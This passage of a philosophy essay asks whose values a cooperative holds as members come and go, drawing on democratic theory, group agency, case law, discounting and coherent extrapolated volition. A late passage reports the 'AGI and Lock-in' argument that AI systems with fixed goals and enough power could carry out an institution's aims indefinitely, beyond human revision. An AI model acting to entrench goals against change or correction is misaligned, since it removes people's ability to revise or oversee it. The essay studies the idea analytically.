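Bengtson himself favours an approach that excludes both the dead and the unborn. He is sympathetic to the idea that democracy is valuable because it lets people in a community relate as equals. He thinks people relate this way only if they can talk and respond to one another's conduct. Nobody can do that with people who have died or will live in a later century, so future people get no say, even over climate policy. This works well for distant generations, but in the cooperative it barely separates current members from future ones, because someone who will join next year may already talk to the founders.

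### Different decisions, different bases

Miller thinks it is a mistake to look for one base that would serve for everything a group decides, as we have so far, because who takes part is only one of three questions. A decision-making body has a constituency (the people who take part), a domain (where and to whom its decisions apply) and a scope (the issues it may decide). Oxford City Council, for example, can decide about rubbish collection in Oxford but not about health services. Ideally the three fit together, and a group makes decisions that apply only to itself, on matters that are properly its own. Where they don't fit, people can change any of the three.

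Miller writes mainly about territory, but the same repairs can be used when membership changes over time. If the cooperative is choosing next year's crop, nearly everyone who will live with the choice already belongs, so today's members are a reasonable constituency. Selling the land to a builder is different, because everyone who joins later will live with the sale. The founders could widen the constituency by including later members. They could instead narrow the domain by granting a ten-year lease, which would apply to fewer later members. Or they could narrow the scope by ruling that no set of current members may sell the land at all. Goodin (2011) accepts a limit of this last kind in *Democratically Binding*. He thinks that in an ideal world no limits are needed on who may vote, but that there should still be limits on what they may vote about.

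Narrowing the domain or the scope is attractive because nobody then has to guess what unborn people would want, but it also means the extrapolation settles less. Miller's account of political equality gives another reason not to settle a lot at once. He argues that a stable group should decide many issues over time, so that people who lose on one can expect to win on others. If a single extrapolation settles everything, the people who lose won't have later decisions in which they could win.

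In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini's scepticism about general principles rests partly on separating three questions about a decision: who should make it, how they should make it, and what they should decide. Being affected by a decision usually bears on how it should be made. A heartbroken suitor has no vote on whom someone else marries, though a decent person will consider the suitor's feelings. Being subject to authority doesn't settle who should decide either. A teacher sets the exam without her pupils' votes, and a person may have an intruder removed from her flat without giving the intruder a say in the rule.

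She describes a harder case from her own experience. In 2016 she was an Italian citizen living in Britain and could not vote in the Brexit referendum or the American presidential election. She thought the American election probably mattered more to her interests, but being excluded from the referendum troubled her more. One reason she gives is that Britain could easily have let long-term European residents vote, whereas opening an American election to everyone it affects would be unworkable. The other is that European residents had moved to Britain on the understanding that they would keep certain rights, and the referendum threatened to change those terms without giving them a vote.

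The cooperative could face a similar complaint. If someone joins in the third year because the charter promises to protect the land, and the founders alone then decide to sell it, that person has a grievance that a count of affected interests doesn't fully capture. People who have not yet joined have no such promise to rely on. But Valentini's method needs a fairly settled idea of what a practice is for. A university has one, while the cooperative is divided over whether its land is for conserving or developing.

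### Representation or consideration

Someone could accept that later members matter a great deal and still deny them a share of the decision. Jensen (2015), in *Future generations in democracy*, argues that people who want to represent future generations overlook the drawbacks. He says that such representation violates political equality among present citizens, may distort deliberation and undermines autonomy. He thinks impartial deliberation that takes sufficient account of everyone's interests is what matters, and that existing democracies could add procedures to achieve this.

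Miller supports the same distinction with the example of a job interview. The candidates have more at stake than anyone else and are entitled to a fair hearing of their merits, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. He argues that, in general, people whose interests are at stake can demand that decision-makers give those interests due consideration, but can only sometimes demand to take part.

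A reply is available even within ordinary politics. Zwarthoed describes the argument that people who must justify their proposals to representatives of the future will take future interests more seriously, and will hear facts and arguments they would otherwise miss. Lawrence and Reder (2025) use the all-affected principle to develop proposals for such representation at the international level. But in this reply, representation is a way to improve how decision-makers consider future interests, so the reply would lose much of its force if they were already well informed and impartial, as a good extrapolation is supposed to make them.

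The disagreement is more fundamental when the aim is to find out what a group values. For much ordinary policy, a decision-maker can protect future people's interests without knowing their values. Almost anyone who lives in a valley a century from now will want clean water and a dam that holds, so an engineer can plan for them without knowing whether they will be religious or what they will think of wilderness.

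An extrapolation takes values as its input, and the founders can fully consider the newcomers' interests without adopting their values. Suppose the 60 conservers think carefully about the people who will join later, want them to have good lives, and conclude that a good life needs open land. They vote to conserve it for the newcomers' sake, but on reflection 70% of the newcomers would rather have houses. The founders have considered everyone and have their facts right, but they have judged what is good for the newcomers by their own standards, so the result is still 60 to 40.

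A defender of consideration can answer that wise founders would take the newcomers' values into account as well as their interests. Perhaps they would, and some might think that the people who will live on the land should have the greater say over it. But the founders would still decide how much those values count, and conservers who think developers misunderstand what makes land worth having may give the developers' values very little weight. The all-affected and all-subjected principles both suggest that later members have their own claim in lasting decisions. If they do, the weight of that claim can't depend on whether the founders approve of those members' values.

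Including those values directly has its own problems. We can predict fairly safely that people will want clean water in a hundred years, but much less safely what they will admire or be willing to give up. Present members also help form those values by choosing which newcomers to admit and by bringing up children.

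## The view that the institution itself holds the values

The third view locates the cooperative's values in its charter, officers, bank account and promises, all of which can stay in place while every founder leaves. Someone might adopt this view to avoid two problems with counting members. Counting future members requires guesses about the values of people who don't exist yet, and counting only present members makes the answer depend on the date.

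In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit distinguish groups from mere collections of people. The passengers in a subway carriage are a mere collection, and they become a different collection whenever somebody gets on or off. A nation, a university or a firm is a group because it can remain the same entity while its members change. If the cooperative is a group in this sense, it is not identical to its 100 founders or to its 100 members ten years later, and its values may differ from theirs.

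### Partnerships longer than a lifetime

Jefferson treated a society's rights as the sum of its members' rights. A year after his letter, Edmund Burke took the opposite view in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). In a passage quoted in The Catholic Thing's *A Fruitful Partnership* (2008), he calls society a partnership in science, art and virtue. He argues that such a partnership cannot reach its ends even in many generations, so its partners include "those who are dead, and those who are to be born" as well as the living.

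Burke argues that a project lasting many generations has members from all of them. An astronomer who uses three centuries of other people's observations is doing part of a job that nobody could finish alone, and it would be odd if its aim belonged only to the people working on it this year. Burke also denies that a single agreement creates a state, and an essay in Law & Liberty contrasts him on this point with Hobbes and Locke. In his view, many generations make the state through their choices, and most members are born into it. Business partners might dissolve their partnership whenever they like, but the state's present members may not do the same.

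Burke's partnership could simply be the partners, in which case everyone who ever belongs should count, and the cooperative's first decade ends in a 75 to 75 tie. It could also be something more than the partners, and its values might then lie in what they have built up together, such as its customs and undertakings. The second reading better fits Burke's reverence for inherited institutions, and only that reading gives a different answer from a count of past, present and future people.

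The American legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld defended a similar position on democratic grounds in *Freedom and Time* (2001). He thinks that self-government, for a nation as for a person, consists in making commitments and living by them over time. He rejects the idea, which he finds in Jefferson, that a people governs itself by following its present will, because someone who acted on each moment's wishes could never keep a commitment. In his view, a constitution records a people's commitments, and the people living under it now is the same people that made them. If he is right, the cooperative's early promise to protect its land is the present cooperative's own earlier act rather than an order from strangers.

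The argument depends heavily on comparing a collective to a person. Someone who keeps a promise she made ten years ago usually remembers making it and knows why she did. A newcomer to the cooperative inherits a promise she had no part in making, a problem Madison tried to solve by treating silence as assent. Rubenfeld gives a good reason for a people to have lasting commitments, but that reason would hold even if "the people" were only a convenient name for a succession of individuals.

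### When a group's judgement differs from its members'

List and Pettit offer a more direct argument that some groups are agents. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) describes such a group as one that pursues its goals flexibly as circumstances change, whose members go along with this, and which speaks through either an authorised spokesperson or a voice constructed by agreed procedures. It can then make commitments and be held to them. The group's agency matters mainly because its judgements can differ from those of most of its members.

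Suppose three trustees have to decide whether the cooperative should build on its land. Under its charter, it should build if and only if it needs the money, the water supply would be safe, and the village is short of homes.

| | Needs the money | Water would be safe | Village is short of homes | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trustee | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second trustee | Yes | No | Yes | No |
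| Third trustee | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every trustee opposes building because each thinks one of the three conditions fails, yet each condition has majority support. If the trustees vote on the conditions and on whether to build, the cooperative will accept all three conditions but reject building, which follows from them under the charter. If they vote only on the conditions and then apply the charter, the cooperative will favour building although none of its trustees does.

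List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem is general. No method of combining judgements on logically connected questions can guarantee a consistent result if it has to work for any consistent views that members might hold, give every member the same influence and treat every question in the same way. To act consistently, a group must therefore sometimes accept a judgement that most of its members reject, and List and Pettit conclude that the group's attitudes are not just a summary of its members' attitudes.

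But extrapolation weakens this argument. The trustees disagree about the water and the housing shortage, and better information might settle both. Once all three agree on every condition, they also agree on whether to build, and their view no longer differs from the cooperative's. A difference would remain only where the conditions involve values, for instance if the third trustee knows the accounts but has a stricter standard for what counts as needing money.

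A group could also have values of its own without those values mattering in their own right. List and Pettit believe that only what is good for individuals matters in the end. The philosopher Carol Rovane (2014) argues that they can't consistently hold this view while accepting that group agents are real. In her view, the unity that makes something a rational agent always takes effort and will, and people can achieve it across a group just as they can within a single human life. If she is right, it is hard to see why a person's settled commitments should count and a group's should not. Someone who sides with List and Pettit can still respect an institution's commitments because people rely on them, but that reason no longer applies when nobody would benefit.

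### How to extrapolate an institution

Yudkowsky's procedure starts from a model of each person's mind. An institution has no mind to model in that way, so extrapolating its values has to start from its records and rules.

1. Collect the institution's stated purpose, the commitments that it has made and not withdrawn, and the rules by which it makes decisions.
2. Where these conflict, rank them as the institution itself does. A charter usually overrides a committee's minutes.
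3. Correct any factual mistakes behind its policies, and add relevant facts that its officers did not know.
4. Apply its own decision rules to the question, including the rules for changing its charter.

Suppose the cooperative's purpose is to hold its land for the lasting good of its members and the village. It has promised the neighbours not to disturb their spring, and it requires a two-thirds vote for any building. For years its officers have turned down every proposal to build because they thought the whole site fed the spring. A survey shows that the north field drains the other way. The purpose and the promise no longer rule out houses there, so the question goes to a vote.

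Members cast the votes, so turnover still affects the result, though the cooperative's rules delay its effect. At the rate of turnover in the earlier example, the developers gain a simple majority during the seventh year but not two-thirds until the eighteenth. For about eleven years, the result under those rules therefore differs from the view of a majority of members, and afterwards the two agree.

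A defender of the institution's values could leave members' preferences out of the last step and ask only which option best serves the purpose. The answer would then depend less on who the members are. But someone would have to decide what "the lasting good of its members and the village" means, and a conserver and a developer would probably disagree. A narrow purpose, such as keeping one windmill in working order, leaves much less room for such disagreement than a broad one.

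### Companies and charities

Courts have long had to say what is good for an artificial body whose members come and go. *Gaiman v National Association for Mental Health* (1971) arose after Scientologists, who oppose psychiatry, joined the English association in large numbers. Its council asked about 300 of them to resign. Under its articles, that request ended their membership. The expelled members complained that the council had breached its duty to act for the benefit of the association as a whole.

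In *Gaiman*, the judge, Robert Megarry, said it is hard to judge what is best for an artificial entity without considering its members, but that no one section of them could stand for the whole. He accepted the combined interests of present and future members as a human equivalent of the entity's interests. He refused to intervene, and added that even if the council had breached its duty to the members, its acts would hardly have been invalid.

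The case shows why the institution's values can seem more basic than those of its members. If enough newcomers join a body to reverse its purpose, defining its values by its current members would let them succeed. But Megarry's formula defines the association's interest by the interests of people, so it is closer to counting future members than to treating the association as having its own values. The council used its power against a takeover, but a council could also use that power to get rid of honest reformers.

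Under British company law, directors must promote the company's success for the benefit of "its members as a whole", with regard to long-term consequences, employees and the environment, among other things, as the UK Supreme Court set out in *Saxon Woods Investments Limited v Costa*. They owe this duty to the company, however, and not to the shareholders who are meant to benefit from it.

Members of an ordinary club may vote for whatever they like, but charity law gives the institution's purpose more authority. In *Lehtimäki v Cooper* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that the members of a charitable company must use their powers in the best interests of its charitable purposes, so they have to consider what those purposes require when they vote.

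When a charitable purpose fails, the doctrine of cy-près allows a court to replace it with a similar one. A well-known example is the 1867 Massachusetts case *Jackson v. Phillips*. Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, had left one fund to turn public opinion against slavery and another to help people who had escaped from it. After the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery, Jackson's heirs claimed the money. The court instead directed the first fund to the education and support of freed people in the former slave states, and the second to poor Black residents of Boston, with preference for those who had escaped slavery.

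This is close to the procedure for extrapolating an institution. The court took Jackson's stated purpose, added a fact he did not know, and asked what the purpose would now require. But slavery remained legal in Cuba and Brazil for another two decades, so a court that put more weight on ending slavery than on helping Americans who had suffered it could have sent the money abroad. The word "near" doesn't determine which feature of a purpose matters most, so the judges had to decide that themselves.

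### When it is still the same body

Extrapolating an institution's values also requires telling the institution apart from its predecessors and successors. *Abbatt v Treasury Solicitor* concerned the property of a British Legion club that had become the Old Castle Club. One judge held that the property belonged to the Legion club's 1954 members, or to the estates of those who had died. Any one of them could then have demanded a sale, which might have put an end to the Old Castle Club. On appeal, the court thought this result would be deplorable.

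The judge had in effect identified the first club with its members, as some philosophers do for groups in general. Pagano (2023), in *Functionalism, Pluralities, and Groups*, defends this view against the usual complaint that it makes changes of membership impossible. If the cooperative simply is its 100 founders, it seems that it can't also be its 100 members ten years later, only some of whom are founders. Yet groups do keep their identity through such changes. Hanschmann (2022) points out in *The Metaphysics of Organized Social Groups* that the Chicago White Sox had different players in 1906 and in 2005 but were the same baseball team.

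A more careful version identifies a group with a complete list of who belongs to it at each moment. The members can then change over time, though the list as a whole cannot. This gives little support to the view that the institution has its own values, because the cooperative's identity would depend on everyone who ever belonged to it. That again suggests counting all 150 members of the first decade.

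Structure is a more promising test. In *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change*, Lasagni (2022) treats an organised group as a pattern of positions and relations, together with the people who fill the positions. A journal's board remains the same board when one editor replaces another. But some positions may require a particular person. The band Florence and the Machine has survived changes of musicians, but it probably could not continue without Florence Welch. A firm built around one founder might be similar.

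Lasagni also allows the structure to change, within limits set by its basis, such as a charter, statute or agreement. Suppose a committee switches from majority voting to unanimity. It is still the same committee if its charter permits both methods or leaves the choice to the members, but if the charter forbids unanimity, the result is a new committee. By this test, the Italian Parliament remained the same institution when it went from 945 members to 600, because the change followed constitutional procedure.

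This test is useful for extrapolation because it shows how far an institution may develop and still be itself. But many groups have no charter. Hanschmann imagines a climbing club of three friends. One picks the climbs, another decides how much time to spend on them, and the third picks the restaurant. The club grows until it needs a president, a record keeper and a treasurer, but hardly anyone would say that a new club had replaced the old one. Lasagni can agree, since nothing in the friends' arrangement ruled out the change, but the limits are hard to find when they rest on unwritten habits. She also leaves open what happens when the foundations themselves change.

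According to stage theory, the cooperative at noon today is a momentary group, or stage, with exactly the members it has at noon, and tomorrow's cooperative is another stage. On this view, the cooperative will exist tomorrow if today's stage has a suitable successor, and which successors are suitable can depend on why someone is asking. A bank that wants its loan repaid and a founder who wants the wood preserved may reasonably look for different kinds of continuity.

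The difference between these theories is clear when a group splits. Suppose the cooperative divides into two, each with half the land, half the members and a copy of the charter. Both new bodies have the old structure, but they can't both be identical to the old cooperative, because they are not identical to each other. One reply is that there were two cooperatives all along, which shared their members and meeting room before the split. Stage theorists find this hard to believe, and they add that groups do split and merge, so the problem is not merely hypothetical. They can say that the old cooperative has two successors, without choosing one as the true successor.

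| Test | Ordinary turnover | Merger | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same members, in its simplest form | A new body after each change | A new body | Two new bodies |
| Same structure | The same body | Depends on whether the rules of each body allow it | Two equally good candidates, unless the rules favour one |
| Stages | Usually a suitable successor | One successor to both bodies | Two successors |

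Stage theory gives the best metaphysical account of the split, but it gives the least help to someone who has to act on the institution's values. If all the conservers join one successor and all the developers join the other, the two successors will vote in opposite ways about their land. The question of what the original cooperative would want on reflection then has two answers or none.

The same thing happened in a real merger. Members of the West Sussex police force had paid into a fund for widows and children before the force became part of a larger one. In *In re West Sussex Constabulary's Trusts* (1971), the court considered whether the money should go to those who were members on the last day of 1967, to all past and present members, or to the Crown as ownerless property. These claims closely resemble the rival ways of counting the cooperative's members. The judge gave the members'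 own contributions to the Crown, so the end of the old body did not automatically entitle its last members to its money.

### Members with different patience

An institution that clearly remains the same body may still lack values that are consistent over time, even if nobody joins or leaves and no member changes their mind.

Suppose that two members differ only in patience. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, the share of its value that a benefit keeps when it comes a year later. One member has a yearly factor of 0.5 and the other 0.9, and the cooperative averages the value that each places on an option. It can have 10 now or 14 in a year. The second option is worth

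14 × (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 9.8,

so the cooperative takes the 10. Now put both options off by a year. Ten in one year is worth

10 × (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 7,

and 14 in two years is worth

14 × (0.5² + 0.9²) / 2 = 7.42.

This time the cooperative prefers to wait, but a year later it will face the first choice again and take the 10. Neither member would reverse a plan this way, because the impatient one always wants the 10 and the patient one always wants the 14.

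Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, use a similar example and show that the problem is general. The impatient member's concern for later years shrinks faster than the patient member's, so the average becomes more patient over longer horizons. They also prove the stronger result that, if members have different discount factors, any method of combining their preferences that is consistent over time and never overrides a unanimous preference must follow a single member's preferences. Majority voting doesn't avoid the difficulty, because it can produce cycles in which one plan beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first.

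The cooperative could instead write its own discount factor into its charter, say 0.7, halfway between those of its members. It would then be perfectly consistent. But consider a project that brings in 48 now, costs 140 next year and brings in 100 the year after. Its value is

- 48 − 70 + 25 = 3 to the impatient member,
- 48 − 126 + 81 = 3 to the patient member,
- 48 − 98 + 49 = −1 at the charter's rate.

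Both members want the project, but the charter rules it out. Jackson and Yariv construct a similar case in which one member cares only about the present and another cares equally about every period. An institution with its own fixed rate of patience will therefore sometimes refuse what all its members want, which is a serious drawback if the institution exists for their benefit.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that a group can respect all its members' patience and still be consistent. Jackson and Yariv assume that the group judges the future the same way whenever it decides. If the group instead multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor every year and rescales the weights to add up to one, it keeps to its plans. In the cooperative, equal weights become about 36% for the impatient member and 64% for the patient one after a year.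 Waiting for the 14 is then worth 10.6, so the cooperative waits as planned. After ten years the patient member has 99.7% of the weight.

Millner and Heal give an example in which shifting weights seem right, though they may sound unfair. Ada and Bertha are twins who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ten years later, Ada has spent far more of hers than Bertha has. Someone who looked only at the future would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would object that Ada has already had her turn. The shifting weights take account of this because each person's benefits are counted from the date of the inheritance.

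Millner and Heal's other example is a nation that discovers oil, with each generation deciding how much to extract. Past and future generations have no say in the decision, so Millner and Heal expect each generation to judge the future afresh, and they expect plans to change. They are describing what would probably happen, not defending it.

People who believe that the cooperative has values of its own think of it as one continuing body, like the pair of twins, but successive groups make its decisions, as in the oil-rich nation. To remain consistent in the way Millner and Heal suggest, it would need a fixed starting date. The founding day is the obvious choice, but weights that start from that day describe the founders, and the calculation leaves out the members who replace them until someone decides how to add them.

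People who decide for others seem to face the same difficulty. When Jackson and Yariv asked laboratory subjects to choose for groups whose members differed in patience, three-quarters favoured the present in the way averaging predicts, and fewer than 2% were consistent. Millner and Heal object that the subjects made only one-off choices. An experimenter would have to ask again later to find out whether someone reverses a plan.

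### Founders' mistakes and fixed goals

A charter may preserve its founders' errors, and correcting the facts will not always remove them. Sometimes an error conflicts with the institution's wider purpose. For example, a London charity that ran a hall for students from the British dominions admitted only men of European origin. In *Re Dominion Students' Hall Trust* (1947), the court removed the colour bar because it defeated the charity's main aim of bringing together citizens of the Commonwealth. This resembles the case of Fred, whose plan to murder Steve conflicts with his belief that hatred never justifies killing.

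Fred also hopes to outgrow his hatred, and an institution may have nothing comparable. If its founders set it up to keep immigrants out of a trade, its purpose, commitments and rules may all support excluding them, in which case extrapolating the institution would only make it better at doing so.

A defender can answer that charters usually include an amendment clause, by which founders admit that they may be wrong, and that an extrapolation following the clause could revise even the main purpose. But amendments come from members, and members who recognise an error in the purpose must be judging it by values they did not get from the charter. The final say therefore returns to the members. The defender must also assume that members will notice the error, although in experiments arbitrary norms have survived after everyone who started them had left. Some theorists prefer to think of a people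 as a process that never settles on a final membership or purpose.

Amending a charter requires people who can read it and disagree with it. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work of human minds, could let an institution pursue its goals without such people. In the past, leaders died, their successors had different aims, and the meaning of old texts became uncertain. Digital storage with error correction could preserve a detailed statement of an institution's goals exactly, and AI systems that share those goals could carry them out without ageing or gradually adopting different ones.

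Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that such an institution could probably pursue almost any goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. It would need enough power to protect itself, which it might have if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. They argue that this is technically feasible but do not claim that anyone will do it. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* attributes past changes in values partly to generational turnover, since children do not simply inherit their parents' values. By contrast, people could choose the values of the digital minds they create and copy those minds exactly.

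An institution of this kind would pass the test of structure more easily than any human organisation. If an institution's values count in their own right, they would seem to count just as much after its last human member has died. Suppose that AI trustees keep the cooperative's land empty for a long-abandoned village. List and Pettit's individualism gives a clear reason to stop, since no one benefits. Hanschmann would doubt that the cooperative still exists, because he argues that an organised group must have members. He could regard the trustees as carrying out the goals of a group that has ended, unless the AI systems have become its members. If the charter allows the cooperative's purpose to be changed only by a vote of members, nobody would be left to change it.

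## The view that a collective should redraw its own membership as it reflects

The fourth view holds that a group can revise its membership as it reflects, so the initial membership doesn't have to be right. Someone still has to decide who belongs at the start, however, and some democratic theorists doubt that a group can make that decision democratically.

### Who votes on who may vote?

Imagine that 20 neighbours ask for a say over the cooperative's land. If only the 100 members vote on the request, they refuse it by 55 to 45. If the neighbours vote too, all in favour, it passes by 65 to 55. The members must therefore settle who may vote on the request, but if they do that by a vote, they must first settle who may vote on that, and so on without end.

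Whelan raised this regress against the all-affected principle. Before the affected people can decide anything, someone has to decide who they are, and if that decision must also be democratic, the affected people have to make it. In a passage that Arrhenius quotes, Whelan calls this a regression "from which no procedural escape is possible". He therefore concluded that democratic theory cannot settle disputes about boundaries, and he hoped this conclusion would moderate the excessive claims people make for democracy.

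Constitutions face a similar regress, which Zurn (2010), in *The Logic of Legitimacy*, takes from the legal scholar Frank Michelman. A constitutional convention has authority only if it follows fair rules, including rules about who belongs. The people have to approve those rules, which requires another set of fair rules. Zurn applies the problem to the United States, where the delegates of 1787 ignored the amendment procedure then in force and slaves had no part in ratifying the new constitution. If a constitution has authority only when the right people adopt it in the right way, this one never had any. The amendments that ended slavery and widened the vote would then have none either, because Americans adopted them under the same constitution.

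Arrhenius answers that Whelan begs the question by assuming that a vote has to determine who is affected. He distinguishes an ideal, which states what people should aim for, from a decision method, which is a practical way to achieve it. Utilitarians want to maximise well-being, but none of them thinks this principle should also determine what well-being is. Democrats can likewise work out who is affected from a theory of which effects matter and the facts of the case. The all-affected principle then ranks possible groups of voters by how closely they match the people affected, regardless of how those groups arose.

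His example is an American referendum on whether to hold a nuclear test in the Nevada desert or near the Mexican border, where the wind would carry the fallout into Mexico. If only Americans vote, they will choose the border. A referendum that gave Mexicans a say would be better by the all-affected principle, and we can see this without holding an earlier vote.

In his 2004 paper, Arrhenius also claimed that the regress has an obvious end, when everybody is included. He later withdrew this claim, because nothing guarantees that each vote in the series will involve more people than the one before. He suggests instead that everyone might ideally vote once on what counts as being affected, and that groups could use that answer from then on. He accepts that such a vote is impossible in practice.

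His main reply fits how most people judge real extensions of the vote. In 1971 Swiss men voted by about two to one to let women vote in federal elections, and hardly anyone thinks women's exclusion from that referendum made the result illegitimate. But Swiss men had rejected the same change by a similar margin in 1959. Under Arrhenius's principle, the all-male electorate was wrong in both years, but only the men could change it. People also disagree about which effects matter, so the cooperative's members could accept his ideal and still argue over whether a neighbour's lost view counts. In practice, a group has to start with a membership that may be wrong and try to improve it.

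### The people as a process

In *The Time of Popular Sovereignty*, Ochoa Espejo (2011) argues that the regress and similar puzzles come from a mistaken picture of what a people is. She asks the reader to imagine a photograph of a man with his fist raised, then a wider shot showing him among thousands in a city square. Many people imagine "the people" this way, as individuals joined in a common will. But the photograph leaves out those who stayed at home or have since changed their minds. It also includes children and foreigners, who on the usual view have no political will to contribute.

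Ochoa Espejo then turns the photograph into a film. The man walks out of the frame and others walk in. No two moments show the same crowd, but over time the viewer notices patterns in the chanting and in where groups form. She compares these patterns to a hurricane or a football match, which are real even though neither is a single unified thing. In her view, a people is a series of events of this kind and is always "in the making or unmaking".

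She argues against the idea that a state is legitimate only if its people have a unified will. Since nobody can find such unity in the present, theorists place it in the past, as an original agreement, or in the future, as the agreement that enough discussion would produce. If the people is a process, it was never complete, and a democrat no longer has to find a moment when it was complete. On this view, the cooperative's founders and its members ten years later are two stages of the same process, and neither has a special claim to be the real cooperative.

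This is a good description of a body with constant turnover, but it doesn't settle who in the cooperative may vote on the land next week. Ochoa Espejo complains that other scholars argue about the franchise without first asking what a people is. She may be right, but someone who accepts her answer still needs a rule for who can vote. The comparison with a hurricane also leaves out the idea of correction. Defenders of the fourth view want to say that a group with a new membership has corrected itself, but a hurricane can change course without having made a mistake.

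### A constitution as an unfinished project

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas saw a direction in the process. In a 2001 essay, which Zurn quotes at length, he described a democratic constitution as a "tradition-building project" with a clear beginning. The founders set out a system of rights that they only partly understand and put into practice. Later generations have the task of realising the rest, and they can treat the whole history, including its setbacks, as a "self-correcting learning process".

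Fair rules depend on democratic approval, and democratic approval depends on fair rules. Habermas responds to this regress by arguing that citizens can achieve both gradually, using imperfect rules to make better ones, including better rules about who votes. On his view, the United States continued its founding when it ended slavery and gave Black men the vote between 1865 and 1870, gave women the vote in 1920, and banned poll taxes in federal elections in 1964.

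Habermas adds that later citizens can learn from the founders' mistakes only if they are "in the same boat", judging by the same standards and seeing themselves as engaged in the same project. Zurn asks what has to stay the same. It could be the words of the constitution, the principles behind them or the founders' intentions, and the choice affects which changes count as corrections. An American might reasonably deny sharing a project with founders who shut out so many people. Habermas's condition also seems to rule out any legitimate democracy that grew from colonial rule or apartheid, because nobody can look back on the rulers of British India or apartheid South Africa as sincere democrats.

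Zurn therefore drops the condition that later citizens share the founders' project. He thinks legitimacy is a matter of degree and depends on how well a political system has done, how it works now and whether it is likely to keep improving. He gives the founders' views no special weight. In his view, citizens should ask only whether their institutions carry on the general project of constitutional democracy, so they can borrow improvements from other countries.

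That is a reasonable test of whether a state is legitimate, but it is less useful for finding out what a particular group values. If the cooperative revised itself by this test, it might become a better democracy without getting closer to its own values. Habermas's demand for continuity was vague, but it at least tied the revisions to one group's history.

In *Between Decision and Deliberation*, Honig (2007) uses a paradox from Rousseau to examine the limits of attempts like Habermas's. Rousseau observed that a new people needs good laws to become public-spirited, but must already be public-spirited to choose them. Turnover makes this problem persist after the founding, because the members who decide whom to admit learned their standards in the institution whose fairness is in question.

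Zurn also reports two more direct objections from Honig, who doubts that anyone can know a constitution's history will be one of progress and thinks that Habermas's theory closes off political conflict too early. Zurn replies that a system can learn only if it remains open to challenge, and that forecasts of progress can rest on its past record. But he admits that such forecasts can fail. After the Russian election of 1996, an observer might have had good reason to expect more democracy, but by 2008 that judgement looked wrong. It may therefore take decades to find out whether a revision has improved a group.

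### CEV as a first draft

Yudkowsky built the same idea into coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The programmers write what he calls an "initial dynamic", a procedure for finding out what procedure people would want instead. The answer could be a better way of extrapolating wishes, a legislature, a constitution or something that isn't an AI. People could also revise who counts, so the living humans in the first round could extend citizenship to chimpanzees for the next.

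Yudkowsky thought that a collective procedure could turn into an individual one but not the reverse, and he called this a "one-way hatch." He therefore objected to giving each person their own extrapolated wish and letting those who want a collective decision choose one. Programmers would have to decide what counts as an individual and how one person's wishes may affect another's, and any mistake would be permanent because separate wishes provide no way to rewrite those rules. He said that he would have started with individuals if the hatch had opened in the other direction.

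Yudkowsky admitted that this was a gamble with other people's freedom. If libertarians are right that nobody may ever impose on anyone else, it is wrong even to start with a procedure that allows a majority to do so. He had once held a similar view but was no longer sure of it. In practice, a majority with power over everyone may not want to give it up. His argument shows that a collective procedure can in principle be undone, but it gives little indication of how likely that is.

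This view faces a circle like Rousseau's. Members have to reflect well to choose the right people to reflect with, but how well they reflect depends partly on who is with them. Yudkowsky answers a similar puzzle about wisdom by extrapolating in steps "from the foothills of your current self". People can't start by asking how they would define wisdom if they were already wiser, so they first ask how they would define it if they knew more and thought faster. They then ask the wiser person who results, and repeat this until the answer settles. A group could do the same, with today's members choosing the second membership and the second membership choosing the third. This breaks the circle, but it gives the first members influence over every later step. Formal models of clubs that vote on their own members examine how long such influence lasts.

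### One round in the cooperative

The cooperative's 100 founders favor conserving the land by 60 to 40. In a first round of reflection, before they turn to the land, they consider whether to include the 50 people who will join over the next ten years. On reflection, 24 of the conservers and 30 of the developers would include them because the newcomers will have to live with the result, so the proposal passes by 54 to 46. The newcomers are 15 conservers and 35 developers, which leaves the new membership split 75 to 75.

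The order of the questions matters, because if the founders had first made a permanent decision about the land, they would have conserved it. Yudkowsky's method for individuals suggests starting with membership, because he would ask whether Fred wants a particular desire to count before asking what Fred wants overall.

The founders could also have passed a revision that excluded the 40 developers. The 60 conservers might have concluded that anyone who would build on the land had misunderstood what the cooperative is for, and voted the developers out.

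| Revision | Founders' vote on it | Conserve | Develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60 | 40 |
| Include ten years of newcomers | 54 to 46 | 75 | 75 |
| Exclude the developers | 60 to 40 | 60 | 0 |

The exclusion has a larger majority than the admission of newcomers, and everyone who remains afterwards approves of it because those who objected have gone. It also produces more coherence in Yudkowsky's sense. Yet most people would say that the conservers have captured the cooperative, while the founders who let in the newcomers have done something closer to correcting it. Neither the size of the vote nor the agreement that follows can explain this difference.

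### Correction or capture

One proposal is that a revision corrects a group if it helps the group keep learning. A similar idea appears in pragmatism, which treats democracy as a kind of inquiry. Festenstein (2021), in *The pragmatist demos and the boundary problem*, argues that people who see democracy this way should remove obstacles to taking part in the inquiry, which gives them general reasons to question political boundaries. By this standard, the conservers have damaged their own inquiry by excluding the people most likely to find its mistakes. The argument is strong for real groups but weaker for a perfect extrapolation, in which the conservers already know every fact the developers could tell them and the exclusion removes only the developers' different values.

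In *Making the People* (2020), an interview with David Cortés Ferrández and Sandra Nava Nieto, Ochoa Espejo suggests another sign of capture. She says that a party is only a group of citizens seeking power, and that when it starts to see itself as The People, it tends to claim a right to exclude everyone else. If a people is always unfinished, no part of it can truthfully claim to be the whole. The conservers make that mistake when they treat their own view of the land as the cooperative's purpose. The sign is less useful when a group's purpose is clear, because a choir can ask a member to leave for refusing to sing without having been captured.

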